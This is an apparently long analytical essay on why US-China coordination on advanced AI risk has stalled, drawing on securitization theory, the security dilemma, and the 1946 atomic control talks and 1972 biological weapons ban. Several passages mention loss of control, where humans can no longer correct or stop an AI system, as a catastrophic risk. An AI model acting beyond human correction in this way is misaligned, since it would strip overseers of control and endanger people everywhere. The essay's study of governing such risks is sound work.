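# Why international coordination on advanced AI risk has stalled: great power rivalry, and AI as a matter for nations or for humanity

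## Threats to a nation and threats to humanity: the terms and the theory

International coordination on advanced AI is the attempt by governments to agree on what the technology could do to people everywhere and what each government will do about it. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work, including systems that developers expect soon. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Since about 2014, scientists, officials and company leaders have warned that such systems could endanger all of humanity. Governments have responded with summits, declarations and talks, but as of December 2026 the United States and China have accepted no binding limit on advanced AI.

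The same few dangers recur in the warnings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list cyberattacks that use AI, biological weapons developed with its help, and loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. Each of these would spread beyond the country where it began, so a government that takes precautions alone only partly protects its people. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, declared in Beijing in March 2024 that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

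### Five levels of coordination

"Stalled" is vague because governments can make progress on one part of coordination and none on another. Dividing coordination into five levels, each generally harder to reach than the one before, makes the term more precise.

1. A shared description of the risk: in November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm.
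2. Exchange of information: American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to compare their views of AI risk.
3. Voluntary commitments: in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
4. Binding rules: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlaws a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate.
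5. Binding rules with verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others comply: under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases.

The last two examples come from arms control because the United States and China have reached neither level on AI. The European Union has a binding AI Act, which Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, describe as the first comprehensive framework of its kind, but it is one bloc's law and commits neither country to anything.

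### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In the late 1980s, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver proposed that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody presents it to an audience as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that extraordinary measures are justified. He called this process securitization. The theory offers an explanation for why governments use secret surveillance and special courts against terrorism but not to prevent road deaths, even though road traffic kills more people than terrorism in most countries.

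A 2024 recommendation to the U.S. Congress illustrates the steps. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The commission is the speaker, and Congress is the audience whose consent it needs. The referent object, meaning whoever or whatever the speaker presents as threatened, is the United States, and the threat is a rival power that might develop the technology first. The extraordinary measure is a crash programme that ordinary budget politics would seldom allow. If Congress agrees, AI gains a new political status; otherwise the commission has only made an attempt, which scholars call a securitizing move.

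Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that the threat does not have to be real for this sequence to work, but the speaker does have to persuade. Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, repeats Wæver's comparison of declaring an issue a matter of survival to raising a bet, because a leader who does so stands to lose more if they fail.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made a different sort of move in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement signed by scientists and company heads. The statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Here the referent object is humanity, the threat is the technology itself, and the audience is every government at once. The signatories called the danger a priority but did not propose an extraordinary measure, or any other, for dealing with it.

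Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, developed the idea of macrosecuritization to describe how issues are presented as security threats above the level of the state. In the cases relevant here, the threatened party is humanity. The national framing presents AI as a matter of one nation's survival or power, with a rival state as the danger. The humanity framing presents AI as a danger to all people.

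Appeals to national threats have advantages over appeals to threats to humanity. Buzan and Wæver observe that states easily cast one another as threats, while speakers have trouble finding an audience for threats to the whole international system. A nation can also define itself against a visible outsider, which humanity lacks. Vuori adds that most states have laws that release money and powers in a national emergency, whereas declaring a global emergency mostly records that a serious danger exists. A president who accepts the national framing can act the same day, but one who accepts the humanity framing has to start by contacting other leaders.

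Vuori also distinguishes several ways of claiming to speak for everyone, two of which are common in arguments about AI. One invokes a physical threat to the species, as the 2023 statement did. The other invokes ideals that would supposedly benefit everyone if they prevailed, as both sides did in the Cold War. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for an American victory on behalf of the "free world" is an example of the second, and in practice its recommendations are much the same as those of the national framing.

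### Sears's theory of failure

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why warnings about humanity's survival so often have no effect. In *Existential Security* (2020), Sears argued that the habits of national security could even make threats to humanity worse. Sears's University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, developed that argument into a causal theory. Sears defended it in October 2022 (scholars often cite it as 2023) and died in March 2023, before turning it into a book.

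According to Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023), the great powers came to agree that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter called for extraordinary action. They reached no such agreement on international control of atomic energy, climate change, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss or AI. Serious people warned of catastrophe in every case, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference.

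Sears argues that because no world authority can speak for humanity or act to protect it, the response to a warning depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus or act as rivals. Within each great power, the national and humanity framings compete for influence over the government. If the humanity framing prevails, the great powers can reach a consensus, which can lead other states to join them. If the national framing prevails, each great power fears the others more than the common danger and puts its own power first.

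Three variables determine which framing prevails. The first is the stability of the global distribution of power. A government that expects to overtake a rival, or to be overtaken by one, has more reason to see a new technology as a way to get ahead or avoid falling behind. The second is domestic politics, meaning the power and interests of those who can persuade a government, such as scientists, generals and firms. The third is political leaders' beliefs about what threatens them. Sears examined three cases at length: the talks on atomic energy that collapsed in 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

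The theory predicts that the national framing of AI should prevail under three conditions. Two already hold, since China's rise has unsettled the distribution of power, and defence institutions and companies that gain from a race have better access to governments than worried scientists do. The third is that leaders fear the rival country more than they fear AI. If they do, warnings should lead to meetings and statements but no limits on anyone. The prediction should change if any of the three conditions changes, for instance if a frightening accident altered what leaders believe.

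Sears finished the work a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly all the diplomacy on advanced AI came later. Sears could not have fitted the theory to that diplomacy, so it is a fairer test than the historical cases.

### The security dilemma

An older explanation needs no speakers or audiences. States live in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them to enforce promises. A state that arms for its own protection cannot prove that it will never attack. Its neighbour, unsure, arms in turn, and both end up less safe than they began. John Herz, a German-American political scientist, named this the security dilemma in 1950. (Herz was no enthusiast for the result: Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, count Herz among the early nuclear thinkers who worried about the survival of civilization.)

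Suppose two states each value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2, and restraint while the other races at 0. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, the expected value of its own restraint is 4*p*, and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. Doubt about each other can therefore be enough on its own to make both states race, even though both like mutual restraint best.

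Now suppose both governments come to believe the warnings about loss of control, so that racing is worth only 1 to each of them whatever the other does. The threshold drops from two thirds to one quarter. On these numbers, a change of framing matters a great deal, although each side still needs some reason to trust the other. Verification provides that reason by raising *p*. But if racing alone is worth 5 in the original example, as it might be to a government that expects the winner to take everything, no value of *p* makes restraint the better choice.

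Much therefore depends on how much governments believe they would gain by winning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, describes models from 2022 that combine the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. A large first-mover advantage moves the example closer to the hopeless case. The review also discusses research on the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union in which prestige drives the competition, and prestige is hard to fit into either theory.

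In the strict form of the security dilemma, framing hardly matters. Leaders may sincerely speak of humanity and still race, because they cannot know what the other government intends. In Sears's theory, framing is part of the cause. The two explanations are hard to separate because the first of Sears's variables, the distribution of power, is also what someone who accepts the security dilemma would examine, and both predict that the United States and China will fail to coordinate.

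Timing can distinguish Sears's explanation from the security dilemma. The evidence favours Sears if a government changes how it frames AI, and then changes its policy, while the balance of power stays the same. It favours the security dilemma if two governments both frame AI as a matter for humanity and still race, or if they reach agreement only after someone invents a workable method of inspection.

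### Is the theory circular?

Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a credible claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and offers extraordinary action as the way to survive, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralize the danger. This definition includes the bad outcome, so it is circular to say that macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity in danger, as some of Sears's admirers have done.

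The claim that the dominance of the national framing causes the weak response is testable, but only if one measures the framing and the response separately. A historian who concludes that the national framing had won because the great powers kept building weapons has assumed the causal link instead of showing it. The evidence for the framing has to come from what officials and advisers wrote and said before the decision.

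Vuori distinguishes the success of a securitizing move from the success of the policy that follows. After 2001 the United States persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies to treat terrorism as a global threat, but the wars that followed in Afghanistan and Iraq went badly. A policy can also succeed without a successful securitizing move. In Vuori's judgment, campaigners for the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons got further with modest humanitarian language than earlier campaigners had with warnings about the end of civilization. This is a problem for the view that only the humanity framing can lead to an agreement. It is less of a problem for Sears, whose concern is consensus among the great powers, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

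The list of cases is also so short that reclassifying one or two noticeably changes the pattern. Belfield, for example, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale, and suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great power consensus.

### What American texts on AI contain

The most direct evidence about how AI is framed comes from a study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, published in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. They collected 25 speech acts, meaning official documents or public statements by people with the standing to influence policy. The sources were US government bodies, US scientific and technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, starting with codes from securitization theory and adding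 others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

"Security" was tagged most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135). "Militarization" was tagged 575 times, "regulation" 457 and "adversary" 255. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times but never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times. This suggests that the two framings appear in different passages and probably in different documents.

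The documents compared show that AI was framed both as a matter for the nation and as a matter for humanity in the United States during the same few years, and neither framing had replaced the other. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67 percent of all codings and regulation 3.34 percent. The researchers also counted 696 references to China. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up only 1.60 percent and regulation 20.32 percent. Most of the scientific and technical texts treated humanity as the party in danger, with exceptions such as Aschenbrenner's essay.

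The researchers also found a division between a language of threat and a language of risk, which cuts across the one Sears drew. The language of threat describes an enemy, an emergency and exceptional measures. In the language of risk, harm has many causes and officials manage it continuously with rules and safety margins. Biden's order uses the language of risk to discuss protecting the nation. The scientists' statements from the International Dialogues use it to discuss protecting humanity, while the 2023 extinction statement, also about humanity, uses the language of threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a speaker describes the threat and what measures follow. If they are right, Sears gave too much weight to the referent object.

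Their evidence supports only part of that. Twenty-five texts from one country cannot show what Chinese leaders think. Word counts show what speakers said but not whether anyone in power accepted it, and a securitizing move becomes a securitization only when it is accepted. They suggest that the first Trump administration leaned towards threat and the Biden administration towards risk, but they call the evidence inconclusive, and nearly all of their texts predate Donald Trump's return to office in 2025. The study does establish that the national framing had not won outright in American public argument by 2024. If Sears's theory holds, the absence of limits must be explained by which audiences listened to which speakers.

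Guo and Zhang offer a third explanation, that coordination fails because the parties are not governing the same thing. In their view, neither rivalry nor fear is enough to account for the failure. They mapped which words cluster together in official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. The word closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was "stability". European, American and Chinese officials who all endorse "AI safety" may therefore have in mind, respectively, a certified product, a reliable system and an orderly society.

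This is a persuasive account of why domestic regulations differ, but it explains less about why the great powers have failed to limit the most dangerous systems. The researchers compared different kinds of documents, including a European statute, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which must account for some of the difference in vocabulary. More importantly, governments can agree on a narrow issue without agreeing on what safety means in general. For example, Washington and Moscow had no common idea of security in 1987, but they still agreed to count missiles together.

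### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry raise a different kind of objection in response to Sears's earlier article. They grant that the humanity framing might work, but question who would benefit. "Humanity" has never been a neutral category, they point out, because people who claimed to act for it, or for civilization, have often excluded others from it and used violence against them. Whoever declares an emergency on humanity's behalf also decides what humanity is and which measures will save it, and in a world of unequal states that will probably be the powerful ones. They fear that security for humanity would become the work of a global elite and extend existing hierarchies.

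They also worry that emergency powers used against mere risks could spread without any natural limit. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm, and such conditions are everywhere. Their example is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world" argument, which they read as ending in surveillance of the whole planet.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related criticism of scholars of existential risk, who often speak for humanity as a whole while their field stays close to elites that help create the dangers. The criticism clearly applies to AI, since heads of the companies that build the systems signed the extinction statement. In a September 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, Sears conceded much of this, admitting that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" in order to create a "humanity" that could be protected.

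The objection also helps explain the stalemate, apart from any question of justice. Vuori notes that speakers who invoke humanity tend to hide whose interests they serve, and that a state that does so is bidding for major-power status. A government therefore has some reason to suspect a trick when its rival claims to speak for humanity. China may see an American proposal to freeze AI development as an attempt to preserve an American lead, and Americans can suspect that a Chinese proposal to share the technology serves China's interests.

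*Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* answers part of the worry by judging securitization by whom the referent object excludes. It holds that taking responsibility for others always involves power but need not mean forcing one's will on them. A runaway AI would threaten all of humanity, so the referent object excludes no one, but a treaty could still leave two governments as permanent gatekeepers of the technology. *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, a work of just securitization theory, instead sets conditions for the measures. Securitizing is permissible when it promises to be the best option for a just cause, and becomes a duty only after plausible and less harmful alternatives have failed. By that standard, the record of summits and voluntary pledges matters morally as well as practically, because it helps show whether such alternatives have failed.

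Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to avoid emergency politics where possible. Rules that make developers report how they train and test large models resemble what governments already demand of drug makers and airlines, and can pass without anyone invoking extinction. But they concede that a government or an international agency could probably register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability only after securitization. Ordinary politics is least likely to deliver the most ambitious limits, which would also give the most power to whoever administers them. Hobson and Corry's objection is strongest against these limits, but it does not show that leaving the matter to rival national security establishments would be any fairer to the people who have no say in either arrangement.

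Perhaps the most useful reply drops the sharp opposition between nation and humanity. Writing about nuclear war, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that security for humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how that could happen with AI. A government that fears terrorists might make laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, and one that fears Chinese spies might force companies to guard their models better. Both measures would also make people in other countries safer. Fear for the nation could also lead a state to bomb a rival's data centres before the rival pulls too far ahead. As a precedent for the hopeful outcome, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons, where states gave up their programmes out of national calculation and only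 afterwards negotiated a treaty.

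## Atomic energy in 1946 and biological weapons in 1972

Sears's two historical cases ended differently. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed handing atomic energy to an international authority but did not reach an agreement. In 1972 they signed a treaty outlawing biological weapons. Scientists had described both technologies as dangers to people everywhere, and both had peaceful uses that nobody wanted to give up.

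### From Bohr's warning to the Acheson–Lilienthal report

Physicists began to warn about the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control, to avoid an arms race. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

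After Hiroshima, governments quickly took up the idea. In November 1945 Bush proposed starting with the exchange of basic science, then introducing United Nations inspections, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of this plan. Byrnes had been a hawk, but he changed his mind after seeing that the bomb was not helping in negotiations with the Soviets, so even this early official support arose partly because the bomb had failed to advance American interests. In December Stalin agreed to the creation of a UN Atomic Energy Commission.

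To prepare for it, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants concluded unanimously that the obvious solution, outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check, would not work.

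The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was political. As long as rival countries ran their own atomic plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to break their word, and the consultants thought no inspectorate could cope with the resulting pressure. The technology made the suspicion worse, because making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb are nearly the same process for most of its length. A country could do almost everything legally and then break its promise at the last step. Inspectors would have to watch every stage, and one uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 of them. They could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would take the job, since it offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Suspicion would also give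 countries a reason to cheat, because a government that thinks its neighbour has a secret programme will want one too. Herz named this problem the security dilemma four years later.

The 1946 plan would have taken all the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant capable of producing bomb material, and research atomic explosives so that nobody could get ahead of it. Countries would carry out the safe activities under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because it would be a violation for anyone other than the Authority to operate such a plant at all.

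The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, which means that whoever controls uranium also controls the bomb. The consultants remarked that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also planned for the Authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

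The most sensitive question was when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee noted in its covering letter that the country would have to stop at some stage, but refused to say when.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reverse order

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch was a financier whom Congress liked and who knew little about atomic energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that eliminated American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

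Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time for long debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that automatic punishment went much further than anything Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system of control was working. The plan also returned much of the mining and refining to private industry, which the Authority would license and inspect.

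Time's *Faces to the Sun*, published that month, reports that delegates applauded the speech and then complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic". They had a point. Baruch made the veto a major issue, but Zaidi and Dafoe consider it strategically almost worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, and no voting rule could change that.

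Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the steps in the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper account of the speech, states would first outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six. The Security Council veto would remain. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Council could impose sanctions under the Soviet plan too. He thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that cooperation among nations was the only guarantee of control.

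Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and neither trusted the other enough to go first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, so Soviet officials would have had to reveal their uranium while the Americans kept their bombs. The United States could then have withdrawn, having learned a great deal and given up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, long before anyone could know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

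Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw how the American plan looked from Moscow. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two things to bargain with, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch, he wrote, was asking it to "reveal her only two cards immediately", after which the United States would decide whether to continue.

Inspection raised the same difficulty. The United States wanted enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme. Stalin ran a closed country and opposed foreign inspection missions, and the information needed to reassure the Americans could also have helped them choose bombing targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

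The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a study of papers from Stalin's personal archive, describes how the Soviet position softened, at least on paper. In October a scientific adviser warned that Soviet diplomats were weakening their case by seeming to oppose verification as such. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and never slowed it. Four decades later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb whatever the diplomats agreed.

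At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was a defeat for the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *international control*, part of a history by the US Department of Energy, says that token debate continued into 1948. By 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

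### Did distrust sink the plan?

Distrust explains how the two governments argued better than it explains why they failed to agree. In a security dilemma, both governments would accept restraint if they could be sure of each other, and Stalin probably would not have accepted it even then. If so, 1946 resembles the hopeless version of the numerical example, in which no degree of confidence in the rival makes restraint the better choice. By the middle of the year, American officials had also given up hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda purposes. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, though they warn that they had far more American evidence than Soviet.

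Many of the people in charge were also not very frightened. Most American policymakers did not look more than about a decade ahead, and they expected to stay in the lead for that long. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Stalin seems to have feared neither the weapon nor an arms race.

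*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, takes this lack of fear seriously. The author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, points out that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb threatened all of humanity or required extraordinary measures. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* suggests that officials tended to treat atomic weapons as something humanity could live with indefinitely because a real solution would have changed the system of sovereign states in which they worked. If so, the humanity framing failed partly because much of its audience never believed it, not only because it competed with the national one.

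### The ban on biological weapons

In 1925 governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but they could still make and store them. In the late 1960s Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons separately, because agreement on chemical weapons looked much further off. It submitted a draft convention to the disarmament conference in Geneva in July 1969, but the Soviet Union objected because it wanted one treaty covering both.

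On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. He also endorsed the aims of the British draft and used the humanity framing, saying that these weapons might cause global epidemics and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

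The convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording protects vaccine research, but it makes legality depend on purpose, which is hard to see from outside. The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used such weapons. The superpowers' version instead sent complaints to the Security Council, where an accused great power could veto any action, the arrangement Baruch had called intolerable. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the parties rely on promises, consultation and voluntary exchanges of information, with no formal inspection process.

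The Soviet Union took advantage of this soon after signing by creating Biopreparat, a network of outwardly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the size of the programme only from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that Soviet officials had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better. The American renunciation was honest, but the Soviet Union had no means of checking it.

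In 1995 the parties began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations. The administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose both defensive research and company secrets. Wasil and colleagues draw attention to the concern about company secrets. The consultants of 1946 had likewise warned that atomic inspectors would pry into industrial secrets, and that Americans would probably resent this as much as anyone.

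### Sears's variables in the two cases

Of Sears's three variables, the distribution of power differs most clearly between the two cases. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons that could not last, the Soviet army dominated eastern Europe, and American troops were going home. Zaidi and Dafoe list rough military parity among the few circumstances that might have made a bargain possible. By 1972 the superpowers were close to parity in nuclear weapons, and neither expected biological weapons to change its relative power. In May of that year they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear weapons.

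American domestic politics also differed. The atomic scientists of 1946 were famous, but they spent much of their energy on a fight in Congress over civilian control of America's own atomic programme. That fight allied Republicans with the military, and both then opposed international control as well. In 1969 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could make the case against germ weapons directly to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to end the germ weapons programme, and the public was angry about a nerve gas test in Utah that had apparently killed thousands of sheep. Nixon overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep an offensive capability.

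Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had the best access to power of any scientist in the Soviet Union. While Meselson was arguing against the American programme, Ovchinnikov argued for the Soviet one and persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce better weapons.

Leaders' beliefs differed in the same way. Nixon said publicly that biological weapons could cause global epidemics. Soviet leaders apparently believed the weapons justified an enormous secret investment and thought Nixon's statement was a trick.

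Sears's theory therefore fits the 1972 case rather well, but only when applied to each government separately. All three variables favoured a ban in the United States, but only the balance of power did in the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and then violated it. Belfield seems right to doubt that 1972 was a case of great power consensus, because the two governments agreed only on a text.

The failure of the protocol in 2001 is harder to explain with this theory. The Soviet Union had been gone for a decade, no rival was nearly as powerful as the United States, and fear of another great power was about as low as it has ever been. The United States still refused verification. The refusal must have had some cause other than great power rivalry, such as domestic interests and doubts about whether inspections would work.

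### Did the ban pass because the weapons were not worth much?

A simpler explanation for the 1972 ban is that the nuclear powers gave up weapons they did not need. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. A country with hydrogen bombs already has a more dependable way to threaten cities. William Safire, who wrote speeches for Nixon, recalled the president saying privately that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

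The treatment of chemical weapons supports this view. They were on the same agenda in Geneva as biological weapons and had the same reputation for horror, and the same leaders were in office. But armies had used chemical weapons in battle and wanted to keep them, and the convention banning them came into force only in 1997. If moral alarm had been driving the negotiations, it would probably have led to a ban on both at the same time. The lack of verification also supports this view. American officials had refused to give up a single atomic bomb without a system of control, yet they accepted a ban on biological weapons without one, presumably because they did not think Soviet cheating would be very dangerous.

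There is also evidence that the weapons were not useless. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread germs across very large areas. That success was one of the arguments for a ban, because a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poor countries more than it helped a superpower. A ban on those grounds still served the national interest, but it took more foresight than giving up a worthless weapon. The Soviet Union plainly did not regard biological weapons as worthless either, even though it had plenty of hydrogen bombs. Its signature is easier to explain by the treaty's weak enforcement, which let it take credit for disarming while keeping the weapons.

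National interest explains the American decision and the weak treaty better than concern for humanity does. Nixon may have been sincere when he spoke of mankind, but his strategic calculation already favoured the same decision, so the case is not evidence that concern for humanity would have been enough on its own. In 1946 that concern conflicted with strategy, and both sides followed strategy. In neither case did a great power give up a weapon it valued highly because of the danger to humanity.

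### What carries over to AI

AI governance researchers mostly compare AI to atomic energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear world. Its author, Sophia Hatz, defends the analogy for three modest uses, none of which requires AI to resemble a bomb very closely: it supplies concepts, helps researchers avoid designs that will not work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

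The political problem of sequence applies to AI almost unchanged. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival will not see any AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They also argue that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The conflict between openness and security also applies to AI. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept intrusive checks on AI only in proportion to the risk they perceive, so their consent depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI is.

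The physical side of the comparison is much weaker. States owned and paid for the early atomic programmes, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, and inspectors would have to see those companies' secrets. Uranium is heavy and rare, and a bomb built from it cannot be copied, but anyone who obtains the files of a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from Soviet spies' theft of Manhattan Project secrets that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not keep rival AI teams far behind.

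For verification, AI is partly like uranium and partly like germs. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and several of the proposals in Hatz's review treat those chips as the nearest equivalent to fissile material. A trained model is more like a culture in a laboratory freezer. It is small and easy to hide, and its uses look the same from outside whether they are peaceful or not. Countries never managed to verify material of this kind under the Biological Weapons Convention.

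AI's civilian value makes the problem worse. In 1946 cheap atomic electricity was only a hope, so the consultants could propose international ownership of an industry that barely existed. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that AI is already a major economic technology used around the world. A similar agency for AI would have to take over, or at least supervise, a working part of the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe also say that additional nuclear weapons add little security once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

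If the 1972 ban depended on the low value of the weapons, the precedent is discouraging, because hardly any government thinks it can do without advanced AI. The precedent is more hopeful about control. Biological weapons were unattractive partly because nobody could be sure of controlling them after release, and an AI system that escaped human control would have the same defect. Even a leader who cared only about their own country would have a reason to hold back if they believed the warnings about loss of control. But Nixon could give up biological weapons and still rely on nuclear ones, while a government that gave up advanced AI would have no comparable substitute.

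## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These are the longest-running talks between states about limiting a dangerous use of AI. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up than biological weapons, which the nuclear powers could do without. Armies already fight with early autonomous weapons, and the strongest military powers want better ones.

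The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A person may still launch it. For instance, a soldier might send a drone to search a valley for tanks, and the drone's software would compare the camera images with stored patterns and strike whatever matched. With a remotely piloted drone, someone watching a screen chooses what to strike.

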